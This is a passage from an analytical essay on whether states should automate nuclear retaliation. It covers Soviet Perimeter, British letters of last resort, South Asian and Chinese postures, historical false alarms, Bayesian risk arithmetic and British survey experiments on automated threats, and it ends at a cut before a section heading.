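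Two other insiders contradicted each other more directly. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, told the American researcher John Hines in 1992 that sensors for light, radiation and pressure could set off a launch even if every commander was dead. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines that engineers had designed such a system but that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it.

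Most of the evidence suggests that Perimeter included human operators. Yarynich, who worked on it, and Blair, who took a darker view, both placed a team at the controls. Whether the team formally held authority or only had procedures to follow matters less than it might seem, because someone could refuse to act in either case. It is harder to know whether anyone would have refused after seismic sensors had detected explosions and contact with Moscow had been lost. The team would have had almost no other information, and its members had trained for this situation.

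RAND lists three routes to an accidental nuclear war: a false indication of attack from Dead Hand, a false alarm from early-warning sensors, and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia. It says Dead Hand allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. This is compatible with Yarynich's account, because the officer he describes in the bunker isn't a national leader.

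### Did Perimeter make Soviet leaders more patient?

Yarynich and another Soviet insider, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side. *Perimeter, again*, a Warfare Sims blog post about Thompson's reporting, quotes Zheleznyakov as saying its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

There is little evidence that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more willing to wait, though it makes sense that a leader sure of retaliation would feel freer to do so. The testimony comes from people with an interest in presenting their work as sane, and no public record shows a Soviet leader deciding to wait because of Perimeter. Soviet planning also moved toward launching on warning. The National Security Archive explains that officials at first thought this was impossible because their warning systems were too poor. Blair has argued that as those systems improved, launching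 on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy. In the same years, the government built the Cheget, a briefcase that lets a leader authorize a launch quickly from anywhere.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter as a safeguard against acting too late, but it also acquired equipment for acting early. That equipment would be hard to explain if Perimeter had completely relieved the pressure to act quickly. Perimeter may still have reduced that pressure slightly for a general secretary facing an ambiguous report. Its design also left the missiles in silos, which made up most of the Soviet arsenal, exposed to attack.

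### Removing the missiles

The two governments also tried to lengthen warning times. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, including every Pershing II. The treaty directly addressed the short warning times from which the argument for automation starts. It did not weaken either side's ability to retaliate, since both kept their submarines and long-range missiles.

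But Russia was still spending lavishly to keep Perimeter modern and on alert when Blair described it in 1993, after the Pershing IIs were gone and the Soviet Union had collapsed. A government that automates because of a particular threat may not reverse the decision when the threat goes away.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. In July 2024 the United States and Germany agreed on plans to station American missiles, including hypersonic ones, in Germany from 2026. Those missiles are conventional, but Russia couldn't be certain of that as one approached. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and at the end of 2025 it announced that the missile was on duty in Belarus. European capitals and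 western Russia are therefore losing the extra warning time the treaty gave them, the only such gain ever negotiated.

### Britain wrote letters

Britain had less time than either superpower. The radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which began operating in 1963, would have given it about four minutes' warning of Soviet missiles. In response, the Royal Air Force kept bombers at the ends of runways with their crews beside them. A 1962 directive gave the head of Bomber Command authority to retaliate if nuclear weapons had exploded on Britain and he couldn't reach the government.

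From 1969 submarines carried Britain's nuclear deterrent, with at least one always on patrol, so retaliation no longer depended on the four-minute warning. Britain still needed a way to decide whether to retaliate if an attack killed its government. It uses letters of last resort, the arrangement O'Brien suggested for American submarines. On taking office, the prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each submarine. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, putting the submarine under an ally's command, and leaving the decision to the captain. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

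The British system requires a great deal of trust in submarine crews, who can fire without codes from the shore. American submarines have needed outside codes since the 1990s. A British captain could misinterpret radio silence, just as a machine could, but would have days to make checks. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

Britain's letters of last resort also count against the idea that deterrence requires certain retaliation. Other governments know that a letter may tell the submarine's captain not to retaliate, yet none seems to have concluded that Britain is safe to attack. As in the game of chicken, an attacker has to worry about even a small chance that the letter orders retaliation.

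### India and Pakistan kept their weapons harder to fire

India and Pakistan should be the strongest case for automation. Islamabad and New Delhi are less than 700 kilometers apart, and the formula above gives a flight time of about six minutes. Roughly the same figure alarmed Lowther and McGiffin, but here it applies to ordinary ballistic missiles fired between two capitals.

Neither country is known to have built an automated launch system or the kind of satellite warning network needed to launch on warning. Both are thought to have stored warheads apart from missiles for most of their nuclear history, so an automated system could have launched few nuclear weapons within six minutes.

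India promised not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a biological or chemical attack, and left the decision to use them to a council chaired by the prime minister. When the government published its doctrine in January 2003, it also announced that it had approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation. These would let other people, rather than an automated system, order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. India has since added missile submarines, which do not have to launch at the first warning of an attack.

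Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, because it wants them to deter India's larger army. It relies on mobile launchers, which are hard to find, and on control by a central military organization, the Strategic Plans Division. Its most worrying choice is the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 to 70 kilometers for use against invading troops. Commanders near the front might have to fire it or lose it, which creates pressure to give them authority in advance to launch it. Pakistani officials say that control stays central, but a war could quickly test this.

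In March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed within minutes. Pakistan protested and asked for an investigation. A Pakistani system set to retaliate automatically against incoming missiles would have had to avoid retaliating in this case too. The two countries were calm at the time, however, and one lucky incident proves little about what would happen in a crisis.

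The South Asian evidence suggests that very short warning times can weaken the pressure to automate. With 30 minutes' warning, launching before the incoming missiles land looks just feasible, and governments spend heavily to make it possible. With six minutes, it looks hopeless, so a government has more reason to make sure its weapons can survive an attack. This could change, because India and Pakistan are both developing missiles that are ready to fire sooner, India now seals some of its missiles in canisters that may hold them with warheads attached, and cheap software might make a six-minute response seem possible for the first time.

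### China is moving toward launch on warning

For decades, American missiles could reach China in half an hour, and China had very little ability to detect them coming. It hid a small force and relied on an attacker's doubt about whether a few missiles would survive, rather than automating retaliation or planning to fire on warning. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), as late as 2019 China had about 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States.

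Zhang now puts China's total at 620 warheads and counts some 320 new silos since 2020. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang attributes the buildup mainly to fears that American weapons could destroy much of a small force and missile defenses might stop the rest. Flight time has little to do with the buildup, since American ICBMs take as long to reach China as they did when its force was a tenth of the size the Pentagon forecasts.

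The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes China's progress toward an "early warning counterstrike", its term for launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds and get an alert to a command center in three or four minutes. That would leave Chinese leaders about as much time as an American president has, at least against missiles from American soil. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* adds that China fired several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024, which looks like practice for launching silo-based missiles quickly. Beijing's white paper of November 2025 mentions better early warning and rapid response but doesn't confirm the Pentagon's claim.

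Independent estimates suggest that the posture is incomplete. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 600 warheads. Most are probably in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded missiles into more than 100 silos. Both could be right, because a missile can sit in a silo without its warhead, but such a missile can't be used to retaliate within half an hour. Either the independent figure is too low, or China is still rehearsing a posture that it would adopt fully only in a crisis.

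Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, finds it likely that China is adopting launch on warning but uncertain how much authority it will delegate or how much confirmation it will require. The Jamestown Foundation has collected conflicting signs. In 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper used American and Soviet false alarms to argue against automated retaliation. In 2025 a missile-force research director won official praise for removing security measures that slowed command. The second sign is more worrying in practice, because a state can speed up its launch process by removing safeguards one at a time, without ever deciding to automate it.

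China has followed quite closely the path the United States took in the 1970s. It acquired silos that were vulnerable to attack and satellites that could warn of one, which gave it the option to launch its missiles before an incoming strike landed.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives rough judgments, especially in the columns on fear and trust, which no government publishes.

| State | Flight or warning time | Fear of decapitation | Trust in officers | Main solution |
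|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1956–1980s | Hours, then 15–30 minutes | High | High for a few commanders | Predelegation, airborne command posts, option to launch on warning |
| Soviet Union, 1974–1985 | About 30 minutes, perhaps 10 from Europe | Very high | Low for missile crews | Perimeter, leader's briefcase, launch on warning |
| Britain since 1963 | About 4 minutes | Very high | High | Bombers on alert, then submarines with sealed letters |
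| India | About 6 minutes from Pakistan | Moderate | Limited, with civilians in control | Separate storage, alternate chains of command, submarines |
| Pakistan | About 6 minutes from India | High | High, with the army in control | Mobile launchers, central military control |
| China since 2020 | About 30 minutes from American soil | Moderate to high | Low | More warheads, silos, move toward launch on warning |

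Warning time is a poor predictor of how states responded. The three countries with the least warning relied on people, while the Soviet Union, which usually had half an hour, came closest to automating launch. Fear of a decapitation strike is a slightly better predictor, but Britain had at least as much reason to fear one as the Soviet Union did.

Trust in officers looks like a more promising explanation. Britain gave its submarine captains everything they needed to fire, while the Soviet Union built rockets that could bypass its missile crews. This fits Horowitz's point that autocrats may prefer software to soldiers who might disobey. Yet Perimeter depended on relatively junior officers in a bunker, which suggests that loyalty wasn't the regime's only concern. And China, where the Communist Party watches its generals closely, is not known to have built anything similar.

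Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they aren't independent, because the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States, China to both, and Pakistan to India. Rich states also had options that poor ones lacked, and Britain could count on an American ally. The cases do refute the strong form of the claim, that short warning by itself forces leaders to automate. They also show that leaders who fear dying before they can give an order will give other people a good deal of control, as Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson did.

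The Soviet Union chose to keep officers in Perimeter. It could have removed them with 1985 technology, since the system needed only simple sensors and a dead radio link. Leaders who rejected automated launch on warning gave up very little, because nobody in 1985 could have built software that reliably told a missile attack from a satellite fault. Their decisions are therefore weaker evidence about the future of systems that fire on warning.

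Secrecy is another reason for caution. Documents proving American predelegation became public about 40 years after Eisenhower approved it, and outsiders learned how Perimeter worked only after the Soviet Union fell. According to SIPRI, there is growing uncertainty about how far states are putting artificial intelligence into their nuclear command systems. If a government has automated its retaliation in the past few years, historians might not find out until the 2060s.

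## False alarms and the arithmetic of automatic launch

Every false warning of nuclear attack so far has ended with somebody deciding not to believe it. An automated system that fires on warning would have to reject false warnings without human help. The false alarms suggest what harm such a system might do, so they bear on the third step of the argument for automation, that a machine would restore the ability to retaliate. They also bear on the fifth, that leaders would accept the loss of control.

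### Nine months of American alarms

The best records cover October 1979 to June 1980, when a run of false alarms led to a Senate investigation. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how officers handled odd readings by conference call. In 1979 they held 1,544 "missile display conferences" about routine matters and 78 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms in those nine months led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever called a "missile attack conference", which brings in the president.

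The most frightening false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when the live warning display showed 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that it looked like a genuine all-out attack and appeared at several command posts. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live display. Engineers could never reproduce the fault. Newspapers had reported incorrectly that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer.

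Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a secret memo, included with a cover note by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at command posts that received sensor data directly noticed the mismatch within a minute. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. Either leaves time to respond when a missile takes half an hour to arrive, but a submarine missile on a flat path might take only 11 or 12 minutes.

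By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's flying command post had left without him aboard. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had gone on alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's memo seems the better evidence, though he had some reason to play the incident down.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. NORAD, which had supposedly sent these warnings, had no sign of an attack.

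The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Officers disbelieved the warning because the sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different warnings. When engineers ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June, the error recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time, no threat assessment conference was needed, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

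One of these alarms is probably the source of the story that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called back to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. June fits better, given the hour and a missile count made up of twos and zeros.

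The first response on 3 June was close to automatic, because Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The alert did little harm, since crews can switch engines off. Even so, the Air Force changed the instructions so that under most conditions the officer would first compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. Brown told Carter to expect more malfunctions and to rely on "human safeguards". American officials reacted to the alarms by adding a human check, which is mild evidence against the fifth step.

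Hart and Goldwater also raised a concern that favors automation. The crews recognized bad data quickly but then seemed confused while they looked for its source, so they might not have noticed a real attack in time if one had followed the stray messages.

### Alarms with a real object behind them

Two of the four threat assessment conferences were not caused by computer faults. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. It was tracking an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), procedure called for bringing in Brzezinski and Brown, and the officers on duty considered doing so.

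On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired several real missiles from near the Kuril Islands as an exercise. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, records that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers saw that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

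The most famous false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives two reasons why the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, disbelieved it: five missiles seemed too few for a real attack, and the system was new. He did not report an attack to his superiors, and later said the decision took him about five minutes. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust.

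Petrov's first reason was weaker than it sounds, because a decapitation strike on the Soviet leadership might have used only a few missiles. Still, he was right that the alarm was false, and his doubts about a new sensor were well founded.

In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark writes that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol. That is true, but the protocol was to pass the warning up the chain, and Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch. A computer with Petrov's job would have removed only one of the human checks that an automated launch system would remove.

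On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket climbing off the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. No official Russian timeline is public, but most accounts say officers concluded within about ten minutes that the rocket would land outside Russia. Relations with Washington were good, and a single missile made little sense as a first strike, although an attacker might have exploded one at high altitude to disable Russian electronics before a larger attack.

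### What a two-sensor rule would have stopped

The table compares two hypothetical automated systems. One launches on a serious report from a single source. The other follows dual phenomenology and waits for reports from both satellites and radar.

| Alarm | What the warning showed | Time people took | Single-source rule | Two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | One missile falling off Oregon | Not public | Fires | Holds |
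| November 1979 | All-out attack | 6–8 minutes | Fires | Holds if it reads the sensors directly |
| March 1980 | Real missiles, one on an uncertain path | 5 minutes | Might fire | Might fire |
| June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A few minutes | Fires if it reads NORAD's messages | Holds |
| September 1983 | Five missiles | About 5 minutes | Fires | Holds |
| January 1995 | One missile off Norway | About 10 minutes | Fires | Probably holds |

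The two-sensor rule does well on this record. Claims that a machine would have started a war in 1979 or 1983 usually assume a very crude machine. Designers could also have programmed in some of the officers' other reasons for doubt, such as command posts disagreeing about the numbers. None of these alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have set off a dead-hand system like Perimeter.

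A rule requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack protects only against faults that affect one kind. In November 1979 the false data entered after NORAD's computers had combined the sensor reports. A simulated attack can include both satellite readings and radar tracks, and a program reading the combined data would have counted two confirmations. The rule also doesn't help when the missiles are real but the estimate of where they are going is wrong, as in March 1980. At the time of the Norwegian rocket launch, Russian satellites mainly watched American missile fields. A program that required satellite confirmation would probably have ignored the research rocket, but it might also have ignored a real Trident missile launched from the same waters.

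The bigger problem is that states relax the rule when frightened. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account of NORAD's procedure, which gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. If any two indicated an attack, that justified high confidence that one was under way. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already indicate an attack, so one faulty sensor could have been enough to justify high confidence. NORAD also worried so much about sabotage that it would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack during a nuclear crisis.

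### RYAN and the problem of biased evidence

The Soviet intelligence program RYAN shows what can go wrong when a government uses intelligence reports in place of sensors to warn of an attack. From 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence collected signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Moscow sent officers abroad lists of things to watch for, such as lights on late in government offices and unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent in alarming reports they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation.

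The lists included only signs of war, so a busy week in London could only make an attack look more likely. In March 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union the "focus of evil" in the modern world and announced a missile defense program. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, then ordered RYAN efforts redoubled, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 1990, American presidential advisers reviewed the war scare and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger," according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Their review also described a KGB computer model that compared the two sides' strength using some 40,000 weighted items.

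More data would not have fixed this, because the collectors were selecting evidence of danger. Software trained on their reports would learn that bias along with the facts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a similar warning by the researcher James Johnson about "baking the biases of states and designers" into weapon systems. However, people wrote RYAN's lists and filled them in, and a program that used only satellite and radar data would not have considered Reagan's speeches.

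### How often an alarm would be real

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real from the frequencies of real attacks and false alarms. Nobody knows the true numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, the warning system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it gives one serious false alarm every ten years.

In an average year there are 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 real alarms and 0.1 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

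0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.1) ≈ 1%.

Ninety-nine out of a hundred alarms would be false, even though the system almost never misses an attack. Medical screening has the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have it.

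The officers of 1979 in effect ordered a second test, as a doctor would. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which uses Pearl Harbor as its example, recommends updating the estimate with each new signal. Suppose a second, independent sensor that would detect 99 percent of attacks is working and shows nothing. The chance that the alarm is real then falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. One minute of checking can lower the chance that much, provided the attacker hasn't disabled the second sensor.

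The result is different in a 30-day crisis with a 1 percent or 10 percent chance of attack. At the usual rate, the chance of a false alarm during those 30 days is about 0.8 percent. The table also shows the results if nervous officers and looser rules make serious false alarms ten times as common.

| Situation | Chance the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1% |
| Crisis with a 1% chance of attack | 55% |
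| The same, with ten times as many false alarms | 11% |
| Crisis with a 10% chance of attack | 92% |
| The same, with ten times as many false alarms | 55% |

The claim that nearly all alarms are false holds in calm times but not necessarily in a crisis. This is the best argument for switching an automated system on only when war looks likely. But the argument depends on knowing the chance of attack, which RYAN misjudged. A program that assumed a 10 percent chance when the true chance was 0.1 percent would assign a high probability of attack to alarms that were usually false.

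Even 92 percent confidence may be too low, because under the threshold worked out earlier, a state that would lose little retaliatory power by waiting should be about 99 percent sure an attack is real before it fires. To be that sure in an ordinary year, it would need a warning system that gives no more than one false alarm every 100,000 years.

### How reliable the machine would have to be

An advocate of automation could reply that the machine would also prevent attacks, by making retaliation certain. Suppose, again for illustration, that it halved the yearly chance of a real attack from 0.10 to 0.05 percent. With one serious false alarm every ten years, and a machine that fires on a fraction *f* of them, the yearly risk it adds is 0.1 × *f*. It lowers the total risk of nuclear war only if

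0.1 × *f* < 0.0005, so *f* < 0.5%.

Automation would do more good than harm only if the machine fired on fewer than one false alarm in 200, or about one every 2,000 years. That limit depends on the assumptions. It would be one in 20 if serious alarms came once a century, and one in 1,000 if automation prevented a tenth of attacks rather than half. The assumption that it would prevent half seems generous, because a president's threat to answer an all-out attack is already believable.

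The calculation also assumes that people never fire on a false alarm, which is the kind of double standard Lowther complained about. If leaders would fire on 1 percent of false alarms, a machine that fired on less than 1.5 percent would still be an improvement.

Nobody could establish by experience that the machine was good enough. To be 95 percent confident that it fires on fewer than 0.5 percent of false alarms, engineers would have to see it handle about 600 of them without firing. At one false alarm every ten years, that would take 6,000 years. Engineers could and should run thousands of simulated alarms, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from a test program and a line-checking message that nobody had thought dangerous.

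### Published estimates

Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed public model of how a false alarm could start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. They ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs from ranges of possible values.

| Input | Value | Basis |
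|---|---|---|
| Display conferences about possible threats | 43–255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm, in calm times | One in three on average | One case, in 1995 |
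| The same, in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

The estimated yearly risk has a mean of 2 percent and a median of 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

The figures for leaders' behavior come from a formula for events that have never happened, and they are probably too high. Barrett and colleagues did not model automation, but a machine that always launched at that stage would raise the one-in-three chance of launch, and the crisis average of one in two, to certainty. The mean annual risk would then rise from 2 percent to about 5 percent. If real leaders are much more cautious than the formula implies, the present risk is lower and automation would increase it by a larger factor.

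Time is one of the model's most important inputs, which supports part of the case made by people who worry about short warning. But in the model, if the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, because leaders would have longer to identify a false alarm. If each country secretly took its forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall to 0.5 percent. Both results count against the fourth step of the argument, that no remedy less dangerous than automatic launch would be enough, although it would be hard to verify where the submarines are.

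Later work has mostly broadened the question without narrowing the range. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, include false alarms among 14 routes to war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how smaller wars could draw in the great powers. They multiply the rate of such wars by the chances that great powers join in, that the war escalates and that efforts to calm it fail. They assess each factor qualitatively and give no overall probability. Their model is relevant to false alarms mainly because it covers how often crises happen, and they expect AI to increase the pressure to escalate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests that forecasting could, in theory, estimate the overall risk of nuclear conflict.

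Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to borrow from the regulation of nuclear power plants and cap the risk of accidental launch, for example at 1 in 10 million a year. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate is 90,000 times that cap. For each possible AI error, such as invented threat data, an analyst would multiply the chance that backup systems miss it by the chance that human operators miss it. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify, but think the attempt would at least show that a promise of human control isn't enough. Multiplying the chances works only if the safeguards fail independently, or if the analyst knows how one failure affects the next. An operator prone to automation bias is more likely to miss an error that the software presents convincingly.

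All these estimates rest on very little evidence. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that such methods can be very uncertain and depend heavily on their assumptions. Barrett and colleagues used alarm rates that were 30 years old, because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s, and assumed that Russian systems behaved much like American ones. They also treated alarms as independent, although one country's response to a false alarm could set off the other's. When journalists asked about this in 1980, an American defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were equally good.

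The absence of accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk above 8 percent. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the Cold War's clean record to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. People can compile lists of false alarms only if none of them led to a nuclear war, so survivors would find the same record whether each alarm had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-ten chance of causing one.

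## Experiments on automated threats and on deference to machines

No government is known to have announced that a computer would decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons, so there is no historical evidence of how other countries would react. Schwartz and Horowitz tried to find out with survey experiments in Britain. Other researchers have tested how readily people accept a machine's advice on military decisions. The results bear mainly on the fifth step of the argument for automation, that leaders would accept the loss of control. Leaders have a reason to accept it if automated threats work, and they could lose control without agreeing to it if people tend to defer to machines.

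### A threat over Estonia

The British scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Every respondent first read an ambiguous threat in which Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though the researchers reminded respondents that Russia has a large stockpile of them.

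Respondents then read a second version in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft. Half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's artificial intelligence would launch the weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected the attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order, and the second group also read that the agencies had confirmed the system was on.

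After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support Britain crossing it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO stayed behind the line.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 British adults in September 2023 and on about 1,060 more in February 2024. The second time, they removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override and the original wording may have exaggerated the difference between the two threats. In October 2024 they used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament (MPs). Because this sample was small, each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

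Both kinds of explicit threat worked better than the ambiguous one. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024, milder wording | MPs, 2024, milder wording |
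|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

The theory behind the experiment, which goes back to Schelling, is that automating a threat makes it more believable and that people who believe it back down. Only the first study, which used the strongest wording, supports both parts. With the milder wording, members of the public found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly less willing to defy it. MPs were less willing to defy it but did not find it more believable.

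The 9-point drop among MPs amounts to about ten people, and it depends on how one groups the answers. On the original seven-point scale, automating the threat moved the average MP by 0.18 points, less than half the effect of making the threat explicit. When Schwartz and Horowitz reduced the scale to a count of MPs who would support crossing the line, automation accounted for about two-thirds of the total drop of 13.3 points. Presumably a few MPs were close to the dividing point and automation pushed them over it.

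Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs backed down from a threat they found no more believable. The first is that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate of the risk when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so chose the safer course. People often avoid gambles with unknown odds, even though a 39 percent chance of a nuclear strike carries the same expected harm whether or not one is confident in the figure. The second is that an MP might find it easier to defend a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

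In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz described the changes in opinion, of 9 to 13 points, as "meaningful but modest". They acknowledged that the results were inconsistent and that many respondents didn't change their minds. This is a fair reading, but elsewhere in the same article they write that automation made the threats "more credible and effective", which is true of only one of the three samples. They also report that belief in the threat rose by over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 people, probably the one in the second study. If so, the milder wording did not weaken that effect.

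### Fear of accidents

The public thought an automated system much more likely to launch by mistake, while MPs saw little difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. They also argue that fear of accidents could help the country making the threat, because brinkmanship works by making the other side afraid of nuclear war.

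But, as in the game of chicken, the other side has less reason to back down if the machine might fire anyway. In the first study, automation raised the estimated chance of a strike by about 12 percentage points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it didn't, so it didn't make backing down more worthwhile. Similarly, by the MPs' average estimates, staying behind the line would lower the chance of nuclear use by 12.2 points with Putin in control (from 38.5 to 26.3 percent) and by 10.9 points with the computer in control. The MPs were still more willing to back down when the computer was in control, so they probably weren't reasoning this way.

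Specialists have worried about accidents too. In the best-known survey of them, *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), Onderco and Zutt questioned 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. A large majority of the experts thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation, though Onderco and Zutt also saw opportunities in these technologies. The two researchers were already presenting the findings in October 2020, according to VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020), so the experts were judging the technology as it stood before ChatGPT. *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (2021), a report from King's College London, also found that many policymakers and experts agreed that emerging technologies make nuclear use more likely.

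These surveys show that the worry was widespread five years ago. They are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because the experts had no more experience of AI in a nuclear crisis than anyone else. The surveys also covered a range of technologies, so the experts' answers aren't directly comparable with those of the MPs, who were judging a single system described in a paragraph.

### What the British surveys don't test

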